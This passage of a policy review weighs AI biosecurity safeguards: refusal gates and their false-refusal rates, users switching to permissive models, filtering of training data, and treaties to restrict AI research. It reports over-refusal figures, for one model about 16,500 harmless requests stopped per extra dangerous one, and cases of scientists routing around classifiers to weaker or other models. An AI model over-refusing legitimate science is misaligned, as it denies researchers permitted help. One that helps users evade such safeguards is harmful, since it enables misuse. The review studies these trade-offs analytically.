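| Opus 5.5 on 5 November | 99 | 433,000 | 4,400 |
| Gate that refuses 74% of hazardous and 2% of harmless requests | 74 | 20,000 | 270 |

The last row roughly matches how Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved in July. Switching from that behavior to Opus 5.5's in November would stop 25 more dangerous requests and 413,000 more harmless ones, or about 16,500 harmless requests for each additional dangerous one.

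The gate would wrongly stop far fewer requests in real traffic. The specialists deliberately wrote many of the harmless prompts to be close to the boundary, whereas most people who ask about biology want help with homework, a diagnosis or a routine laboratory method. If only 5 percent of harmless requests were as difficult as the BioTIER prompts, and the gate wrongly stopped 1 percent of the rest, it would stop about 31,000 harmless requests instead of 433,000. That is still more than 300 for each dangerous one, mainly because dangerous requests are so rare.

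The safeguards may also stop fewer dangerous people than the 99 percent figure suggests. BioTIER tested each question on its own, outside any conversation, and didn't test deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. Someone with a serious plan would ask many questions and might need only some of the answers.

### Where refused questions go

Marshall and colleagues also checked how much a person could learn by switching models. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. Five more models raised the total to 388, and every model usually refused the other ten. Most of these alternatives were not among the leading closed models, four of which together answered only about 60 percent of the hazardous prompts in July. Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total.

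These figures measure how many refused questions another model will answer. They aren't a displacement rate, because they don't count how many people try a second model. An older model's answer to a hard question may also be wrong. Still, the figures show that one company's refusals can't keep most of this information from someone willing to try another model.

The saponin test on bede.im suggests that open-weight models can be good alternatives for harmless questions. Constantinides and Quick chose a question with little published research and a counterintuitive answer, and the open-weight models' reports were factually accurate. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored ten points higher than Claude Opus 5, but both ran at their maximum effort setting and Opus 5 did not. When all the models ran at "high" effort, no open-weight model scored better than Opus 5.

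The test had one question and one grader, Quick, who also wrote the question and co-wrote the post. DeepSeek's score rose from 60 to 85 percent when the authors changed only the effort setting, so a ten-point difference between models may mean little. The test is reasonable evidence that a biologist can find a useful substitute when a model refuses to write a literature review, but it can't show how open-weight models compare on long research projects.

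No survey seems to have measured how often scientists switch models after a refusal. The closest evidence is an interview in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) with Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted their work. He gave no figures, and his company benefits when customers use several models.

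Anthropic's own investigations provide more direct evidence. In one case from 2026, a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service began using another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse. The platform's developers treated refusals as a problem for their customers, who included university researchers. This is a clear example of displacement, but the people involved were already breaking Anthropic's rules, so ordinary laboratories may not respond the same way.

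When users can switch to another model, one model's refusals hinder research less but also prevent less misuse. A biologist who gets an equally good answer elsewhere loses only a few minutes, but someone planning an attack can switch just as easily. Refusals therefore work best when the model that refuses is much better at dangerous tasks than rivals that would answer, and only slightly better at ordinary ones. If it is much better at both, its refusals protect more people but also hinder scientists more. If it is better at neither, its refusals make little difference to anyone.

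### The case for the gates

Supporters of strict gates can argue that the leading models have a dangerous advantage. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Marshall and colleagues, who worry that people will seek out permissive models, agree that open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones, though they are catching up. Controlled experiments have begun to test the separate question of whether help from an AI model makes real attacks more likely.

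If the danger is real, a gate can be worthwhile even with thousands of mistakes. Suppose each wrongly stopped request costs a scientist $5 of working time. At Opus 5.5's November rates, stopping one dangerous request would cost about $22,000. If each dangerous request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, its expected harm is $1 million. Even if 95 percent of the people stopped got equally dangerous help elsewhere, the gate would still have a benefit of $50,000 per dangerous request, more than it costs. If the chance of disaster is one in ten million, the benefit falls to $5,000 and the gate costs more than it saves. These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer again depends mostly on an estimate of risk that nobody can make with much confidence.

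Anthropic's September report is the most detailed public evidence of the risk that model restrictions are meant to address. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. This supports both sides of the debate over restrictions, since some state-linked scientists evidently use Claude for sensitive biology, but most of the work was harmless even among the users Anthropic had most reason to suspect.

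The report describes five cases in more detail. In one, a researcher was planning experiments on how a severe form of bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. If that is right, the classifiers reduced the danger without stopping the project. In another case, scientists working to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity continued their research despite blocked requests and bans.

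The other three cases show how hard it is to judge intent. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The applicants wanted to know which genes disable the body's defences, knowledge that could help someone weaken or strengthen a virus. The remaining two involved venoms and toxins that might become painkillers or weapons. Anthropic's classifiers let most of this work through by design, because their main purpose is to keep novices from making known weapons that could have catastrophic effects.

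Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat. It points out that most of the scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even an honest answer about a project's purpose could be misleading. It concludes that a classifier can't allow all beneficial work while blocking all harmful work, and that verified access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

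That conclusion is only partly convincing. Checking a scientist's institution should keep out impostors and people with no scientific reason to ask. But a respected institute can also do dangerous research, and Marshall and colleagues warn that intentions are harder to verify than identity and that approved users might share their logins. Verified access would probably do more to reduce wrongful refusals than to expose a state programme with good credentials.

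Outsiders can't check much of Anthropic's evidence, because only the company can see the conversations, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of biosecurity preparedness in the Obama administration, read the report before publication. She told The New York Times that it offered real-world evidence that bad actors were trying to use advanced AI covertly (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

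The gates would be more effective if open-weight models refused dangerous requests too, and some developers are trying to build such models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 percent of harmless ones. These figures cover all kinds of harm and come from a different test, so they aren't comparable with the BioTIER results, but they suggest that developers of open-weight models face a similar trade-off. Developers also can't recall or correct a model that people have already downloaded, so an older permissive model like DeepSeek-V3.1 will stay available even if every new one is strict. A gate therefore adds protection only until a permissive open-weight model is as capable as the gated one. As with other delays, its value depends on how much people do in the meantime to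 prepare for an attack.

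## Experiments on what withholding knowledge from AI models protects and costs

To learn whether an AI model's refusals prevent harm, researchers have to do more than count them. They can give some people AI help, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups achieve. They can also train a model with and without hazardous material and compare what the two versions can do. Researchers have tried both methods, mostly in biology.

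### Novices in a virology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a working laboratory. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

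Participants had eight weeks to complete five tasks without a teacher: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Laboratories use this harmless virus to carry genes into cells, but the work resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

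The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial compared nearly unrestricted AI help with no AI help. In practice, a gate would still let people use AI for most questions. The difference between the groups is therefore close to the most help that a gate on these models could have withheld from novices.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
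| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial's main measure, in the first row, shows no statistically significant difference, and only the last row does. There were other signs that AI helped, though. The AI group finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added later that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

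So few people finished that the trial could not settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. The result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what a novice could do in a laboratory, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

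The trial's participants were mostly students learning common laboratory skills, so a strict gate would also deny honest beginners any help that AI gave these students. If AI really does save a student six days on growing cells, a gate that blocks questions on the subject would make the work take six days longer for every such student.

### How far the result has aged

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and they caused some of the participants' failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list and choose a method for joining them before they did any laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, which suggested that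 most lacked the practical skill.

Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical step was as high as 41 percent. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better.

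A new trial would therefore probably find a larger effect, but 41 percent may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. People who chose the right pieces despite poor advice were probably more capable or careful than the rest. Novices may also make mistakes when following correct advice.

Scientists disagree about how much protection a lack of practical skill provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that lack of skill is a weak defence, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. They base this judgment on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on measurements.

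AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of these tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Participants were assigned to groups less strictly than in the laboratory trial, because for most task sets they picked tasks from a shared spreadsheet that gave their starting group, but a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

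No one seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one every six months, and on that schedule at least two more would have finished by now. It says the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, not the cost. Tests of the models alone are a poor substitute. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in these tests are no longer informative and that recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks that may matter for real risks.

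Even a large effect in a laboratory trial would not translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is one of the few attempts to link trial results to harm, but experts and superforecasters have been wrong about this subject before. They had expected AI to raise the completion rate in the 2025 trial from 12 to 27 percent.

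### Removing hazardous text from training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning certain information by removing documents from its training data, instead of blocking its answers. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove a separate safety classifier.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on all of their data and some on filtered data. They drew up a list of terms common in scientific papers on dual-use biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

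The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects, and did no better than chance on a test where they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology. The effect withstood far more additional training on the missing subject than earlier safeguards had, but enough training could still undo it.

The filter's effect on harmless biology knowledge is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested for damage with high-school and college biology questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. The study therefore shows that a filter can preserve a model's grasp of history and common sense, but not how much less useful the model would be to a virologist.

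For the last stage of training, their weaker filter used a second program to check the documents flagged by the word list and keep those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 percent, so nearly half of those the word list caught were probably harmless. The second program can make mistakes too, but a word list is clearly a crude way to identify text on a dangerous subject.

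A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects less where the information is easy to find, but the model's ability to use supplied information could help companies that keep their models' weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one model without the hazardous information and connect it to a restricted library for trusted users. Verified scientists could then use the model with that information, and the company wouldn't have to train a second one.

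These models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of their size. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data.

### Design models trained without viruses

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do and to design new molecules. When training Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

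Nobody has published results for an otherwise identical Evo 2 trained on the missing viruses, so its scores alone can't show how much the omission weakened it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for another family of models, ESM-2. The researchers trained versions of several sizes with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. A score of 1 means the model's ranking matches laboratory measurements exactly, and 0 means it has no relation to them. The table shows how removing viral proteins from the training data changed the largest model's score.

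| Proteins tested | Sets of measurements | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-viral | 186 | Almost none |
| All viral | 31 | −0.12 |
| Retroviruses (the family of HIV) | 6 | −0.34 |
| Flaviviruses (the family of dengue and Zika) | 3 | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Influenza family | 9 | −0.02 |

The filter hardly affected biologists who don't study viruses, and its effect on virologists depended on the virus. The model became much worse at predicting mutations in retroviruses, which would matter to someone studying how HIV becomes resistant to drugs. It became hardly any worse on influenza, the subject of the long dispute over gain-of-function research. A filter can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have gained, and ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses, so a better model might lose more on influenza. The figures come from one training run for each version and, for some virus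 families, very few measurements.

Maiwald and colleagues treat any loss of ability on viral proteins as a success for the filter. But the same predictions could help someone design a vaccine or make a virus harder to treat, so the drop of 0.34 limits both beneficial and harmful uses. They acknowledge that their tests measure ability, not the capacity to cause harm.

A narrower filter could preserve more of a model's useful knowledge. In a medium-sized model, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11 percent of the data. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8 percent, about 42 times as much, but the model's loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large as with the narrow filter. The narrow filter also had little effect on other virus families. Developers could therefore leave in the many viruses that infect only bacteria, as Evo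 2's developers did, and still remove much of the ability that worried them.

The missing data may matter less for some tasks. *ViroBench* (2026) tested genome models on identifying viruses and their hosts. Models trained on a wide range of viruses consistently beat much larger models trained on none, but the largest version of Evo 2 rivalled models built specifically for viruses. A conventional program that looks for similar sequences also beat some AI models on certain tasks. Laboratories therefore have good alternatives for identifying viruses, but perhaps not for predicting the effects of mutations.

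Maiwald and colleagues cheaply restored nearly all of the lost ability by training the models further on the missing proteins. A virology group with programming skills could do the same, and so could someone who intends harm. The filter mainly restricts people who lack those skills, including many honest biologists.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a comparison in hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a similar approach with computer security. Before it released its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the later stages of training and kept general programming tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores from the company's own test, in which models attack real software flaws.

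| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the most useful because it comes close to isolating the effect of the removal. After the removal, the model's success rate fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, and its failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls such a comparison rare and worth having, but more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. An attacker who can try several targets may hardly notice the difference. The gap could be wider or narrower on harder tasks.

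The comparison with Kimi K3 shows how fast the ability grew, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the removal, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Without the cuts, its score would have risen by 57 points, and the removal cancelled about a sixth of that gain. According to Maier, Moonshot had never deliberately trained the model to hack, and the ability came along with broad programming data. This may explain why the removal had a limited effect. Breaking into software relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, while a fact about a particular virus is easier to leave out.

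The scores also don't show how many attacks the removal would prevent. Anyone who finds the released model too weak can use DeepSeek's, which did better on the same test. The test doesn't measure how much the removal hinders defenders either, who look for the same flaws to fix them. Moonshot itself argues that open models help people check old programs that rarely get a security review. A fuller comparison would measure how well both versions find and repair flaws.

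### The missing experiment

These experiments suggest that developers can remove specialised knowledge from a model with little damage to unrelated subjects. The harm falls mainly on people who work in the restricted subject, but researchers either didn't test how well the model helps with that work or counted the loss of that help as a success. As for protection, the laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models helped novices modestly at most, and nobody has measured how much 2026 models help them in a laboratory.

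No one has yet measured how a model's safeguards affect scientific output. Researchers could randomly assign working biologists to use a model with either its usual safeguards or looser ones, then compare how many projects each group finishes and how good the results are. Both groups should be free to use other models, because some biologists would get their refused questions answered elsewhere. The trial of novices can't replace this experiment, because experts ask harder questions and are better at spotting wrong answers.

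Companies could run such an experiment without giving anyone access they would not otherwise get. If more qualified organisations apply for verified access than a company can admit at once, the company could choose the first group by lottery and compare that group with those still waiting.

The experiment would need about 390 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the share of projects that succeed within a year from 50 percent without a gate to 40 percent with one. Researchers could recruit fewer scientists if they randomised short tasks instead, such as analysing a dataset or planning an experiment, so that each scientist worked sometimes with the gate and sometimes without it. This design would miss projects that scientists never start because they expect refusals, but it would give the first direct estimate of how much a gate hinders the scientists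 who work with it.

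## Proposals to restrict AI research itself

Some researchers want governments to close part of AI research itself. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They think that nobody knows how to control such a system and that it could cause human extinction. The treaty would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

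### What the draft would restrict

The United States and China would lead a coalition that tries to include every country. Some of its rules would limit training, the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
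| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

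Article VIII of the draft deals with research. It restricts work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and names four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
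- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Under the draft, research on particular applications stays open if it doesn't advance general abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

A new international office, the Research Controls division, would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft doesn't say which class each of the four kinds of work belongs in.

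The division would also interpret the boundary and revise it, sometimes at the request of researchers. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the boundary immediately for 30 days. To last longer, the change would need approval from an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, each with a veto.

Article IX describes how governments would monitor researchers. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with people working near the boundary of restricted research, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people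 attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

### Why restrict research as well as chips?

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing power alone would soon stop working. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. The largest cluster that anyone could own without monitoring, 16 H100s, would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency kept tripling each year, then after four years the same cluster could match a model trained with that much computing today in nine days. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

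They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

The calculation assumes that progress would continue at its past rate. That rate comes from a period when companies had more and more chips for testing ideas, so a limit on training alone would probably slow research too, though by how much is unknown.

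Three of the same researchers had earlier considered a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). They wrote that restricting algorithm research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". Rival countries could check the halt fairly easily, because advanced chips come from a few dozen large factories. They judged that governments could already shut down factories verifiably, but that defining and prohibiting dangerous research would take significant further work.

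The two positions are compatible, because the draft treaty lets chip production continue. Governments could halt chip production and leave more research open, or allow production and restrict more research. Halting production would also sacrifice the ordinary uses of new chips, and it achieves less the later it starts. Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years, so many of the chips that a halt in 2025 would have prevented probably exist by now. The same paper's plan for a late halt does include a ban on algorithm research.

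### Would the research move elsewhere?

A ban in one country would probably achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, its closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, another country might catch up within a couple of years. The research could also become more dangerous if it moved into secret military projects, because outsiders can't check their precautions.

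The proposal tries to make membership attractive and evasion difficult. Only members could buy AI chips. The coalition would sanction countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If both Council members agreed, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspections.

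The answer is convincing for projects that need thousands of chips, but less convincing for research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed. As with the unilateralist's curse, one group could undo the restraint of all the others by publishing an efficient method.

The draft's precedents for restricting research are also weak. It cites American export controls on cryptography, which didn't stop academics from publishing, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed to keep deferring only a few experiments.

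### Would it discourage safety research?

Safety researchers use many of the methods that make AI more capable. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both easier to control and more useful. Article VIII doesn't mention safety research, so a scientist with a new training method would have to judge whether it "materially" advanced general ability. The penalties could be severe, which would make scientists even more reluctant to do such work. A footnote suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

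Defenders of the draft can reply that much safety research would stay legal, such as studying how an existing model reaches its answers, and that researchers could ask the division before starting. Work near the boundary could continue as controlled research. These provisions would help if the division answered quickly. But the treaty relies on the research it might discourage more than most closures do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once the field had solved safety problems successfully for years, so rules that slowed safety research would also prolong the closure.

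### Can anyone draw the boundary in advance?

Applications are hard to separate from general advances. Google researchers, for example, introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper about machine translation, and a regulator applying Article VIII might well have classed that project as a harmless application. The draft also exempts "scientific discovery", but an AI that could make discoveries in any science could make them in AI research too.

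Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude programs such as spellcheckers. They keep it broad because banning only today's methods would encourage people to invent others. Their main safeguard is that the division can revise the boundary as it learns more, and scientists who cross it by accident can report their findings through a secure channel.

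The approved list for medium-sized training runs is a better safeguard because an inspector only has to check whether a method is on it. Inspectors can also check a limit on operations by counting, as they can with the 14-day limit on growing human embryos. Neither the list nor the limit on operations would have helped anyone identify the transformer as dangerous while it was still an idea on paper. The list would also delay useful new methods until the technical body approved them.

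### Who would control the body that decides?

Scientists could ask the division to clarify or change the boundary, but Article VIII gives them no right of appeal. Either the United States or China could also veto a decision to reopen a field, even after new evidence had shown that the research was safe. Even without such a veto, the American rules on recombinant DNA stayed strict for too long.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers to track researchers and monitor computers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse, they recommend narrow powers, shared control and openness.

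Another MIRI report, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), only partly supports this reply. They rated several possible futures for their risk of locking in a harmful regime, and gave an international halt the same middling rating as continuing today's light regulation. Only a US government race for dominance was rated worse. They favored the halt overall mainly because they rated it much safer on loss of control and misuse. Anyone who doubts those dangers would have little reason to accept the new powers.

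### When would a state choose to pause?

Critics of a moratorium often say that each country would do better by racing, whatever the others did. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to find out when this is true. Their model has two countries, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses to race or pause.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the advantage of winning. If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both states get −C. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and wins has none. Racing also makes a state more likely to win.

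In one case the paper considers, the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). At the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | 0.18 − 0.12C |
| State races | 0.69 − 0.12C | 0.43 − 0.15C |

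When C is below 1.6, both states race, because racing is better whatever the rival does. When C is above 8.9, both pause, because pausing is better even if the rival races. Between those values, each state will pause only if it expects the other to pause, so a treaty with good inspections could lead both to do so.

The general condition for pausing when the rival pauses is

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − P) − 1,

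where r is the risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, B is the boost from racing and P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state with a large lead has a high P and therefore little reason to race. If the leader has a 90 percent chance, it will pause whenever C is above about 1, but the laggard will keep racing against it until C reaches 3.7. Between those values, the leader's restraint doesn't persuade the laggard to stop.

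The result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, a safer race is also slower, but the table changes only the risk and keeps the speed advantage fixed, for two equal states. The last two rows are not in the paper.

| Risk if a racing state wins | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
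|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1% | 38 | 171 |

A government that thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction might set C above any of these numbers. A government that thinks it would be serious but recoverable, and unlikely to happen, would race. Governments therefore need to agree on both how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

The model also makes pausing more attractive than it would be under a real moratorium. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, and neither loses anything by waiting. Under the draft treaty, nobody would have one for a long time, perhaps decades. If a state valued that outcome no more than losing the race, C would have to reach 5.7, rather than 1.6, for it to pause alongside its rival.

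Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. They leave out additional countries, which would probably make a pause harder to sustain, and domestic politics, which may reward short-term decisions. They also treat the race as a single choice, although real governments could change course after seeing what their rivals did.

The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cites open letters, American polls and new safety institutes. These are good evidence that the concern has spread, but weaker evidence that leaders would give up an advantage over a rival. One of its examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. The paper makes a sound case that racing isn't always in a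 state's interest, but it doesn't show that today's governments meet the conditions for a pause.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies face a similar dilemma, and one of them has slowed down on its own. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to make its behaviour more reliable. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

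Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who gives the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

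The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. This fits Scher and colleagues' argument that limits on training do little if research goes on. However, the estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, so nobody can yet check it against events. It also measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft, the delay could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive no later.

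Rules about how companies use new models could have a larger effect. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would add about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The model comes from Lifland's own group, so this result does not independently confirm Lifland's estimates.

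Like Anthropic, OpenAI has paused work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After some earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei opposes a general halt. He thinks it is infeasible, would forgo great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

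### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Supporters of a treaty often cite nuclear weapons as proof that countries can control a dangerous technology together. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many warn against copying nuclear institutions directly. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies develop most of it, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger.

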